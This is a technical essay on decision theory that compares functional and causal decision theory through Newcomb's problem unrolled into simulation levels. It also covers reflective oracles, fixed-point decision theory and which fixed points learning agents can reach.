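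Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose it defects at depth t and beyond. To deter this, pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2's program could defect at that depth, and to deter that, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t. It remains an open question exactly which equilibria can be supported by simulation without shared randomness.

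## Which levels of the simulation an intervention changes, 2010 to 2024

The pirates' programs could cooperate at some depths of simulation and defect at others. Functional decision theory doesn't allow this, because its agent chooses one output for its decision function, and this intervention changes every level where the function runs, including the real decision. In causal decision theory, the agent intervenes only on the real act and treats the simulations' outputs as settled.

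### A name for the output

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the theory as an equation. The agent has beliefs P, a graph G of what depends on what, and an observation x. Its decision is

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E[V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a)].

V is utility and E is expected value. The quotation marks mark the variable in the agent's model that stands for the function's output. For each action, the agent sets this variable to that action, recalculates everything that depends on it according to G, and notes the expected utility. Causal decision theory has the same form, except that the agent sets a variable for its physical act.

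The function appears on both sides of the decision equation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this self-reference "harmless" because the agent needs a variable that names its output but doesn't need to know the variable's value. A 1938 theorem of Kleene's shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself, so the name can refer to the function the agent is running. The do-operator then overwrites the variable, so the agent never has to work out what its value would have been.

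*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) represented a decision as the output of an abstract computation before the equation appeared. The forum post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* suggests that the overwriting may be necessary to stop an infinite regress, in which the formula models its own output to choose that output. Similarly, in the section on econometrics, the do-operator cut the unstable loop by holding x at 4.

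The self-reference is harmless only if G already shows what depends on the function. Suppose the agent's model contains a predictor's program but no arrow from the function to the prediction. If the program works by running the agent's function, the agent must run the predictor to find the prediction. The predictor runs the function, which needs the prediction and so runs the predictor again. Overwriting the variable doesn't stop this, because the variable doesn't appear in the predictor's code. The agent has to recognise its own function in that code and draw the arrow itself.

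Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given and call inferring it from observation perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, had already explained that the agent must recognise its algorithm even in another programming language or in obfuscated code, and must work out how a change in its output affects algorithms that only resemble or predict it. In their example, an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent using the right graph expects 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, but an agent that looked only for exact copies would miss the connection.

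The regress can also return through a second input. Suppose two diners run the same function and want to eat together, preferably at restaurant A. One observes the number 1 and the other the number 2. Setting the output for 1 leaves the output for 2 unchanged, so the first diner needs to know the output for 2, which depends in turn on the output for 1. She can avoid this by choosing a policy, which gives an output for every possible observation. The best policy sends both diners to A. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer this version of the theory.

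### Newcomb's problem, level by level

We can unroll Newcomb's problem into levels to see what the intervention does. This construction is our own, not Yudkowsky and Soares's.

We assume the predictor runs the agent's function on the same problem. The agent at level n faces an opaque box that the predictor filled or left empty depending on s(n−1), the output of the level below, and then chooses s(n). Level 1 has no level below it, so the starting guess s(0) determines whether its box is full. The real agent, at level N, gets $1,000,000 if s(N−1) is "one box", plus $1,000 if s(N) is "both boxes".

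Suppose N is at least 2 and every level takes both boxes. The table shows the effect of switching some levels to one box.

| Levels switched to one box | Opaque box | Real agent gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | empty | $1,000 |
| Only the outermost | empty | $0 |
| Only the one below the outermost | full | $1,001,000 |
| Every level | full | $1,000,000 |

An outermost-level intervention changes only s(N). Taking both boxes then gains $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds, so a causal agent takes both. An all-level intervention replaces F with the same constant output at every level. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so a functional agent takes one box. The table also shows that one-boxing costs $1,000 at the outermost level and brings in $1,000,000 at the level below.

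If the level index stands in for time, an intervention at only the outermost level resembles a one-off intervention, because it sets a single value and leaves F unchanged. An intervention at every level resembles a sustained one, because it replaces F.

The analogy fails in two ways. First, a one-off change to an economy has after-effects because the economy keeps running, but nothing runs after the outermost level, so a change there has none. Second, a change at a lower level has after-effects only if the levels above respond to it. A FairBot would copy the change all the way up, whereas an agent that always takes both boxes would ignore it.

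The analogy also fails because the agent, unlike someone outside an economy, can't literally carry out either kind of intervention. By the time the agent at level N chooses, the levels below have finished, so it can't hold them at a value. It can't change the outermost level alone either, because a deterministic function can't give two different outputs for the same input. The two theories disagree about which of these impossible interventions the agent should imagine.

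### What the intervention cannot reach

Even an intervention at every level leaves the starting guess unchanged, because that guess is not an output of the function. If N is 1, the predictor just guesses without simulating anyone, so a functional agent that knows N is 1 takes both boxes.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor who tosses a coin. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. On heads, she fills it with probability one half. This is a form of random stopping, and it makes her right 75% of the time. One-boxing therefore yields $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000.

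More generally, let the predictor simulate with probability r and otherwise fill the box with probability g. An all-level intervention gives

one box: $1,000,000 × [r + (1 − r)g]

both boxes: $1,000,000 × (1 − r)g + $1,000.

The guess adds the same amount to both lines, so it cancels out, and one-boxing is better whenever r is above 0.001. When two FairBots met, however, every level copied the guess, so it determined the outcome even if stopping was very unlikely.

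So the predictor's method can matter more than her accuracy. Suppose a second predictor is also right 75% of the time, but she never simulates anyone and instead goes by where people grew up, which correlates with how they choose. For her, r is 0, so a functional agent takes both boxes. An evidential agent considers only the correlation, so it takes one box with either predictor.

This may help explain a complaint in the forum essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the theory fails to one-box in most instances of Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares want their theory to make this kind of distinction. In their version of the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and abstaining doesn't remove it. Their agent smokes, as a causal agent does. I think they are right about the lesion, but because of this distinction, an agent that knows only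 a predictor's track record can't apply the theory until it forms a view about r.

### Not knowing one's own level

So far the agent has known that it is at level N, but a simulation of the agent would presumably believe this too. Several authors have therefore proposed that a causal agent should allow that it might be the simulation. If it is, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, and no new kind of dependence is needed.

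If the predictor always simulates the agent once, and the agent gives each position a credence of one half, one-boxing comes out ahead by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent unsure of its level thinks it controls either the prediction or the real act, but not both, whereas an agent on the functional account treats its output as determining both.

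The argument for one-boxing because one might be a simulation requires a simulated agent to care about the real agent's money. An agent that cared only about what it would receive itself would have no reason to one-box on these grounds.

It also requires the right credences. The predictor who tosses a coin creates three possible positions: real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails. One view, halfing, keeps a credence of one half in each result of the toss and splits the tails half equally, giving 1/4 to being simulated. The other, thirding, makes each credence proportional to the expected number of times the agent occupies that position, which gives 1/3 to each. (Both names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss.)

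Both views recommend one box here, but they disagree if the transparent box holds $400,000. Evaluated in advance, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $650,000.

| | Credence in being simulated | Expected gain from filling the opaque box | Expected gain from taking the $400,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halfing | 1/4 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | $333,333 | $266,667 |

A causal agent that uses halfing takes both boxes and does worse on average. There are on average 0.5 simulated agents and one real one, so the advance calculation compares 0.5 × $1,000,000 with 1 × $400,000. Thirding gives the right answer because it only divides both sides of this comparison by 1.5.

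The best advance policy is the one with the highest expected utility before the problem begins, counting what it implies about everyone whose behaviour depends on the agent's. Piccione and Rubinstein proved a general result in 1997: if all of those others are exact copies, a causal agent that uses thirding and expects to follow the best advance policy has no reason to deviate from it.

Cooper and colleagues extend this to others who depend on the agent in less simple ways. In their example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin, Theodora, with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0. Theodora chooses twice, forgets the first choice before making the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

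F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea before each choice, then with probability 5/6 did what the majority of them did and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore think of herself as one of seven agents, six simulated and one real. Her expected utility in advance is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected utility in advance | Does a causal agent using thirding stick to it? |
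| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | no |

The best advance policy, 0.88, passes, but so does 0.36, the worst policy available. Cooper and colleagues prove that a policy passes exactly when expected utility in advance doesn't slope upwards from it in the direction of any action. The slope is zero at both 0.36 and 0.88, because expected utility is lowest at one and highest at the other. The causal agent's comparison of single acts depends only on this slope, so it doesn't distinguish them. If Dorothea deliberates in small steps towards the act that looks better, she moves away from 0.36. She ends at 0 if she starts below 0.36, and at 0.88 if she starts above 0.36 but below 1. So the starting guess affects where an agent ends up even if it has the right credences about its level.

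Any finite number of simulated choices gives a polynomial in p. In a second version of the example, F(p) is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1, which isn't a polynomial. Cooper and colleagues therefore let Theodora run more and more simulations per choice, so that the results approach the true F. Once the number is large enough, the only policy that passes is always to cooperate, which is also the best advance policy. They prove that any continuous dependence has a series of approximations like this, whose passing policies converge to the best advance policies. If the dependence is differentiable, they can also assign suitable credences without taking a limit.

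A jump in F can make the method fail. For example, a predictor might fill the opaque box exactly when the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least 0.5. The best advance policy is then to one-box with probability 0.5, which guarantees the million and collects the transparent box half the time. A causal agent will randomise only if it is indifferent between the two acts. For any given credences about its level, it is indifferent for at most one amount in the transparent box, and that amount shouldn't affect those credences. Cooper and colleagues go further and construct a problem in which no reasonable credences work. They count credences as reasonable if they never rule out being an exact copy that may exist and give no weight to situations that never occur.

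### Graphs that separate the act from the rule

The outermost and all-level interventions also appear in a notation without levels. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give each variable in a causal graph a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's decision is its decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this rule to the decision and to the prediction's mechanism.

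The theories differ in what they do to this graph:

- An evidential agent conditions on the decision. This is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction.
- A causal agent intervenes on the decision. This cuts the arrow from the rule, so the prediction stays as it was.
- A functional agent intervenes on the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

Intervening on the decision changes only the outermost output, while intervening on the rule changes the F that runs at every level. Each intervention corresponds to an experiment. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, one could measure the effect of a decision by assigning acts to agents at random, as long as the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. In Newcomb's problem, agents assigned to take both boxes would average $1,000 more than those assigned to take one. One could also assign rules at random before the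 predictor examines the agents. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxers would average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

Intervening on an agent's decision rule is not enough to give functional decision theory. If twins have identical source code that compiles separately for each of them, physically changing one twin's compiled rule leaves the other's unchanged. A functional agent therefore imagines the code compiling differently everywhere, which MacDermott and colleagues call logical causation. They admit that no one knows, even in principle, how to learn the effects of such a change by observation or experiment.

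A further difference concerns observations, and it shows up in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts the million in the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An updateless agent evaluates rules as if it had not yet looked, whereas an updateful one takes what it sees as given. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories:

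| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | both | both | defect |
| Updateful functional | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

The updateless causal agent is the most informative case. It takes one box because the predictor's model comes from the agent's physical rule, so changing the rule changes the prediction. It defects against its twin because neither twin's compiled rule causes the other's. An all-level intervention can therefore mean either changing a program before anyone copies it, which an engineer could do, or changing a function's output everywhere, which no one can do.

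MacDermott and colleagues also use the graphs to avoid contradictions. In some versions of the transparent problem, the predictor fills the second box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box. An agent that takes both boxes when the second is full, and only the second when it is empty, makes every prediction false. This is the swap from the first section, and it has no fixed point. The contradiction disappears if the prediction depends on the agent's rule, for instance on what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

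### The case against changing every level

Causal decision theorists reply that the lower levels have already run. *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, part of Schwarz's notes on a book by Arif Ahmed, gives two arguments for taking both boxes. The first is that taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. The second is that if the agent had certain information about the opaque box, often imagined as coming from a friend who has looked inside, it would be rational to prefer taking both. Schwarz's companion post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, states the principle behind the first argument, which is that an agent should never choose an act that they know will leave them worse off than some identifiable alternative.

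The objection is strongest when both boxes are transparent. An agent that follows functional decision theory leaves the $1,000 behind even though it can see the million. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* calls recommendations of this kind bizarre.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the guarantee depends on what we hold fixed. Changing the act while holding the prediction fixed is like imagining that a working calculator gives 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If we instead hold fixed the match between prediction and act, switching to both boxes makes the agent poorer. Each theory defines a dominated act differently, so we can't use dominance to choose between them. This answer seems right to me when the box is opaque, but less satisfying when it is transparent, because the functional agent then compares outcomes by imagining an empty box while looking at a full one.

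Soares defends this way of reasoning in a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To decide what to do, a predictor must imagine the agent in situations that may never arise. An agent looking at a full box should therefore act as if it might be in one of those imagined situations, where its choice determines whether the situation becomes real. An agent that reasons this way is close to being unsure which level of the simulation it is in.

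The anonymous commenter in the dialogue accepts that functional decision theory is best in advance, but says that someone who cares only about their own life from now on should follow causal decision theory once they are in the situation. Before the predictor has run her simulation, a causal agent would bind itself to take one box, since changing its program would physically affect every later run. The theories therefore disagree only about levels that have already run. Even for those levels, Soares denies claiming to control the past. In *notes on can you control the past*, he says that his decision procedure controls the future of each of its instantiations, including the one that the predictor ran.

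Yudkowsky and Soares also give an argument that doesn't depend on sympathy for one-boxing. In their version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. They offer a causal agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict the coin, so choosing a city with it gives an even chance of survival instead of certain death. But the causal agent has deliberated until it is undecided and already values its position as if it had an even chance, so it considers the coin worthless and refuses it. For an agent that changes every level, the coin is worth nearly $500,000, because the toss result, like a starting guess, is not an output of the function that Death has simulated.

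## Fixed points chosen without iteration, 2015 to 2026

Death and Newcomb's predictor both predict the agent by running its function, and a chain of such simulations has to stop somewhere. An alternative method, based on the fixed-point reading, is to require only that everyone's predictions be correct together. We then look for such predictions by some means other than repeated simulation, and choose among them if there are several.

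### Asking instead of simulating

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes programs that predict each other without running each other. The programs return 0 or 1, can toss coins, and can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. Each query asks whether a given program M returns 1 with probability greater than a given p. M may consult the same oracle, even about M's own output.

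An oracle is reflective if it follows three rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability above p, it answers yes.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random and with any odds.

The third rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, the program would return 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no and q would be 0. So q must be 1/2. The man in Damascus avoided contradiction in the same way, by breaking his tie with a particular probability.

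Take a program that makes the same query but returns 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Then q can be 0, 1/2 or 1, since each value makes the oracle right about the program. So there are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers to the same query.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one fixed point exists by considering all programs at once. They use an infinite table that gives the probability of a yes for every query, and the probability of eventually returning 1 for every program in every state of its memory. If a program's next step is an ordinary one, its entry must equal the entry for the state it moves to. If the next step is a coin toss or a query, its entry must be the weighted average of the entries for the two possible next states. The entry for a query must be 1 if the program's probability of returning 1 is above the query's threshold p,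 and 0 if it is below p, but can be any probability if the two are equal. A table that satisfies all these constraints is a fixed point, and an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that there is one. As with Brouwer's theorem, the proof gives no way to find it.

The table also covers programs that never halt. Two naive copying programs that simulate each other run forever, and the constraints require only that each state have the same entry as the next. Any probability satisfies them, so the oracle assigns one arbitrarily. The result now depends on this assignment instead of on a starting guess.

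### Nash equilibria from queries

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program E that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2,

asks whether this is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. In one of Fallenstein and colleagues' examples, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375, the oracle answers no, and the agent takes the $20.

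E simulates the world once for each action. The world may contain other agents of the same kind, but each makes only one query, so the simulation ends. The agent is causal because E changes only the agent's own action, not the other agents' behaviour. Two such agents therefore defect in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, even with identical code.

When several of these agents play a game, the probabilities with which they act form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also comes from some reflective oracle. Take the game from the section on circular definitions in which two prisoners each confess or keep quiet. Revision left them with no valid conclusion. If each expects the other to keep quiet with probability s, confessing is worth −5 + 2s and keeping quiet is worth −10 + 8s, and these are equal at s = 5/6. The game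 therefore has three symmetric equilibria:

| Probability that each keeps quiet | Expected payoff to each |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | −5 |
| 5/6 | −3.33 |
| 1 | −2 |

Each row corresponds to some reflective oracle. Any of these oracles gives a definite answer, and both prisoners get the same answer because they consult the same oracle. But the definition does not single out the oracle under which they get −2.

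Fallenstein and colleagues also derive oracles from equilibria. For a finite set of queries that refer only to one another, with a limit on how many queries each program makes, they construct a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. For the program that returns the opposite of the oracle's answer, the game has three players. The main player can play 0, for a payoff of 1/2, or 1, for a payoff equal to the probability that the program returns 1. That probability has to depend on the oracle's answer, but if it depended directly on the main player's move, she could influence her own payoff. So a second player represents the answer, and the payoffs of a game between the second and third players force the second to play 1 with the same probability, x, as the main player. The program then returns 1 with probability 1 − x, and the only equilibrium has x = 1/2. Any method for finding Nash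 equilibria will therefore find the oracle's answers for finite sets of this kind.

### An oracle computed in the limit

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that an ordinary program can produce, for each query, an endless series of provisional answers that converges to the oracle's answer. We can never tell how close the current answer is, whereas we could for a contraction with a known constant.

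The program lists all possible queries, then searches through partial tables of answers. At stage k, a table holds answers to the first k queries, each a probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The search tests the table by running each program in those queries for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle and allowing a margin for rounding. For example, if a program already returns 1 with probability above p, the table's answer to that query must be yes. When a table passes, the search extends it to stage k + 1, moving each old answer by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, and backtracks if no extension passes.

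Suppose the first program on the list returns the opposite of the oracle's answer and needs four steps to finish. At stage 3 it hasn't returned anything, so a table that answers yes with certainty can pass. When the program finishes at stage 4, the table's answer can have moved only from 1 to 15/16. With that answer the program nearly always returns 0, so the correct answer was no. Every extension of that table therefore fails, and the search goes back to tables with answers closer to 1/2, which is the only answer that survives in the limit.

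Nested simulation would alternate between 1 and 0 forever here, because each level responds to the one below. The search discards a bad table and tries another instead of responding to it, so a repelling fixed point is no harder to reach than an attracting one. Greater depth means a stricter test of consistency, not more levels of self-simulation.

The search also relies on the fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's answers gives tables that pass at every stage, so the search never runs out of tables. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search backtracks to any given stage only finitely often, and the series of tables settles. The choice is still arbitrary. For the program that returns 1 when the oracle says yes, tables that answer 0, 1/2 or 1 all keep passing, and which one the search keeps depends on the order in which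 it tries them.

Because some reflective oracles are limit computable, programs can't in general use reflective oracles to decide whether other programs halt, even though the oracles answer questions about what programs return. If they could, a program with access to a limit-computable oracle could use the halting answers to calculate the oracle's answer about itself, and then do the opposite. Its output would involve no chance, so the oracle would have to predict it correctly, which contradicts the program doing the opposite. Leike and colleagues explain that the oracle's random answers at the threshold remove just enough information to prevent this.

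Iterated self-simulation works when later stages never withdraw what earlier ones established. In *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, Sung (2026) studies a process that starts with no observations of a machine and adds, at each stage, whether the machine has halted by the next step. No finite stage is a fixed point, because the next stage always adds an observation, but the limit is the least fixed point. If the machine halts, some finite stage shows it, but no finite stage can show that the machine runs forever. Kripke's theory of truth similarly starts from "undefined" and only adds truth values.

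### Players who predict each other

Leike and colleagues wanted to use the oracle on a problem about learning. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule end up close to a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, provided each gives positive prior probability to what the others will actually do. Such a prior is said to contain a grain of truth. But a player's best reply to a set of strategies usually lies outside the set, so other players who considered only that set would have ruled out her strategy.

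In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one small set of strategies contains the best reply to any mixture of its members. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If tit for tat is added, the best reply to some mixtures falls outside the set.

With a reflective oracle, the set can contain every strategy that a program can compute with the oracle's help. This includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best replies to mixtures of strategies in the set. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply a solution. They also extend the oracles to more than two actions by giving each action a threshold. The thresholds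 must add up to 1 so that they form a probability distribution.

Players whose priors contain a grain of truth can still fail to reach an equilibrium if they don't know the game. In Leike and colleagues' example, two players repeatedly choose one side of a coin, and the first wins when they match. The first plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time and the second one third. Each could do better, but each has a prior under which any departure from its routine would very likely bring zero reward forever, so neither experiments. Players who use Thompson sampling pick a hypothesis at random according to their current credences, act on it for a while, and then pick again. This makes them explore enough to end up close to an equilibrium.

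All of this assumes that the players share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues write that this assumption is hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of one mind. Two players with different oracles could each be consistent and still mispredict each other, for example if one prisoner's oracle predicts that both will confess and the other's predicts that both will keep quiet. The computability result doesn't make a shared oracle more likely, because not all reflective oracles are limit-computable. An oracle can assign any probabilities to a program that never halts, including ones that no program could approximate.

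### Choosing the best consistent belief

Reflective oracles make predictions consistent without ranking the consistent outcomes. FixDT (fixed-point decision theory) also ranks those outcomes. Scott Garrabrant named it, and Abram Demski described it, crediting most of the ideas to Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat.

In FixDT, an agent's beliefs are a map b from probability distributions to probability distributions. If the agent were to adopt the distribution p, b(p) is what it thinks the true probabilities would then be. An ordinary prior is the special case in which b is constant, because the world doesn't react to what the agent believes. The agent must meet two constraints:

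- The epistemic constraint is b(p) = p, so that adopting p doesn't make p wrong.
- The instrumental constraint is that, of all such p, the agent adopts one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose someone must leap across a chasm, and her chance of success equals her confidence. Then b is the identity and every level of confidence is accurate. The epistemic constraint alone therefore doesn't determine how confident she should be, but under the instrumental constraint she should be certain of success. In the first section's example, FixDT likewise has both copies choose the better restaurant, whereas nested simulation only returned the guess. Demski requires b to be continuous to guarantee a fixed point. An agent can then only approximate a claim such as "I give this sentence a probability below 1/2", using a map that falls steeply instead of jumping.

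FixDT does not need a separate list of actions, because a robot's motor can respond directly to the robot's belief about whether the motor will run. Suppose that when the robot assigns probability p to the motor running, the motor runs with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is the same curve as in the examples of the three copies and the two restaurants, with attracting fixed points at 0 and 1 and a repelling one at 1/2. Iteration from a belief of 0.4 leads towards 0, so the motor stays off. If running is worth 1 and not running is worth 0, the fixed points have expected utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. FixDT selects the fixed point at 1 whatever the robot believed before, and the motor runs.

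Demski contrasts this with the two kinds of iteration discussed above. If b is a contraction, as Banach's theorem requires, nested simulation is reliable, but there is only one fixed point, so FixDT has nothing to choose. Skyrms's deliberation can have several equilibria, but an agent that approaches one of them step by step can't easily consider how good the others are. FixDT instead needs an exhaustive search, or some other method that is guaranteed to find the fixed points. I think being able to compare fixed points is an advantage of the fixed-point reading for agents that can carry out the search, but it depends on the agent having the right b.

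### Which fixed points can an agent learn?

A robot that doesn't know how its motor works has to learn b from experience. It observes only whether the motor runs, not probabilities. A second motor runs with probability 2p − 3p² + 2p³. It has the same fixed points as the motor above, but 1/2 attracts and 0 and 1 repel.

| Belief that the motor will run | How often the first motor runs | How often the second motor runs |
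| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.172 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.448 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.552 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.828 |

Suppose the robot's belief is 0.9 and it is weighing two hypotheses, the first recommending 0.95 and the second 0.85. With the first motor, the squared distance from the actual frequency is 0.0005 for the first hypothesis and 0.0149 for the second, so the first gains weight and the belief rises towards 1. The second motor swaps the two errors. The robot then learns to lower its belief, which drifts towards 1/2, although a belief of 1 would be accurate and twice as valuable.

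Demski argues heuristically, without a proof, that agents can probably learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones. This is a serious problem for FixDT, because the attracting points can be terrible and the repelling ones excellent. The slope test applies again, even though the agent no longer simulates itself, because its beliefs go through the iteration in real time as it learns.

Even an attracting point can stay hidden. Go back to the first motor, and suppose that the robot gives weight w to a false hypothesis, b(p) = p/2, and the rest to the truth. Apart from 0, a fixed point of the mixture must satisfy

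(1 − w)(3p − 2p²) + w/2 = 1.

The left side is at most 1.125 − 0.625w, so there is no solution when w is above 0.2. The robot's only consistent belief is then that the motor will stay off. The motor does stay off, as both hypotheses predicted, so neither loses weight and the robot never finds out that it could have turned the motor on. If w is 0.1, the highest fixed point is about 0.936 and the motor runs 98.8% of the time. The false hypothesis predicted 46.8%, so it soon loses its influence.

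An agent could escape by trying out beliefs it doesn't expect to be accurate and seeing how the world responds, but it would violate the epistemic constraint while doing so.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, sees no problem with settling for attracting fixed points. She describes an agent that watches two switches without knowing which one follows its beliefs and which behaves like a fair coin. If the agent always chooses an attracting fixed point, only the switch it controls will show a clear bias, so it can learn which one that is and then set it as it likes. If the switch instead responds to the agent's beliefs in a way that makes fixed points repelling, there might be only one fixed point, which would leave the agent nothing to choose.

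Her answer is convincing for motors, whose designers can choose the response, but less so for forecasts, where the public determines it. In an example of Demski's, a news network finds that there are always about 5% more bank runs than it predicts. Zero is a fixed point, because a forecast of no runs would come true, but it is repelling. A forecast of 100 leads to 105 runs, an honest correction to 105 leads to about 110, and so on. If the network reports 10% less than its honest estimate, each estimate is 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times the last, and the number of runs shrinks toward zero. But once viewers learn to undo the reduction, the 5% growth returns. The reduction also defeats the purpose of the epistemic constraint, because the network no longer reports what it believes.

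The network's method resembles active inference, a theory that agents act by predicting that they will succeed. A designer could similarly build a motor that shifts the robot's probabilities towards the better outcome before acting on them. Good outcomes would then become attracting fixed points, but the motor would need information about which outcomes are good. Demski objects that this moves the decision into the motor.

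### Agents smaller than their worlds

Wyeth and colleagues also apply reflective oracles to an agent that is uncertain about its own future choices. The agent predicts these choices from a model of itself, as it predicts everything else, and picks the act that looks best given those predictions. Earlier work on such agents assumed that the agent's actual strategy was among those it considered possible, but did not show how this could be so. A reflective oracle makes this assumption hold. A shared oracle is also easier to accept here, because the agent shares it only with itself.

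*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same device for its self-predicting agents. The prior favours worlds with short descriptions, and a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so each agent starts out expecting others to resemble it. The agents evaluate acts evidentially, so one that knows it faces a copy cooperates in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents use the same kind of oracle but defect in that game, so what agents do depends on how they evaluate their acts as well as on a consistent set of predictions.

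No physical agent has a reflective oracle, so we might picture these results as what agents approach as their computing power grows. What happens in that limit may depend on how the environment's computing power grows alongside the agent's. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models an agent as a process that runs inside a finite part of its environment, and notes that the environment then always has a greater capacity than the agent.

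We illustrate this with an example of our own. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. A player of depth n simulates the other at depth n − 1 and plays the best reply. The simulation ends at depth 0 with a fixed guess. We then let both depths grow without limit.

| First player's depth | Second player's depth | Who wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n + 1 | n | always the first |
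| n | n + 1 | always the second |
| n | n | the first and second in turn, as n increases |

A player who is one level deeper predicts the other perfectly, however large n is. If the depths are equal, each player wrongly treats the other as one level shallower, and the winner changes each time n goes up by one. With a reflective oracle, each player wins half the time. So "unlimited computing power" could lead to any of these outcomes, depending on how much of it the other player has.
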